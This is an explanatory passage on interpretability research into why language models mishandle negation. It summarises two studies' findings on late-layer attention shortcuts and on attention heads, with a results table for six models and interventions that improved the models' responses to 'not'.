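### A working mechanism and a wrong answer

A model's internal response to "not" may be in the right direction but too weak to change its answer. For example, it might prefer "frog" to "dog" by 5 units when the sentence says that the animal is an amphibian. If adding "not" shifts the preference 4 units towards "dog", the model still prefers "frog" by 1 unit.

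Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in six models with roughly 7 billion parameters. Their "sensitivity" is the share of examples with a shift in the right direction, including shifts that leave the answer unchanged, which the TCE excludes. The last column shows accuracy after they disabled attention in the later layers.

| | Accuracy without "not" (%) | Accuracy with "not" (%) | Shift in the right direction (%) | Accuracy with "not", late attention disabled (%) |
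|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |

"Not" shifted the models' preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, so they were not guessing, which would give 50% with two possible answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to shortcuts in late-layer attention, which favour words that commonly go with the negated word, such as "frog" with "amphibian". They disabled attention from a given layer onwards by letting each position draw information only from itself and the first position in the text. In every model, this worked best when it started in the second half of the network.

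This raised accuracy by 8 to 21 points, which is good evidence that late attention contributes to the errors. But it eliminated only 18% to 38% of them, and the gains may be somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best starting layer using the same examples. The bias seems to form early in training, since accuracy on negated sentences in earlier versions of OLMo 2 first fell sharply, then recovered and levelled off.

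Yoon and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared correct answers with failures. In Gemma 3 12B, one attention head normally retrieves information from words such as "Spain". Negation reduced the head's attention to those words from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model answered correctly, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. When the researchers doubled the effect of negation on selected neurons, the model stopped repeating the original answer in about 41% of the failures.

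They then trained the model to respond more strongly to negation when it was more confident of the original answer. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from the training benchmark, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on five other benchmarks.
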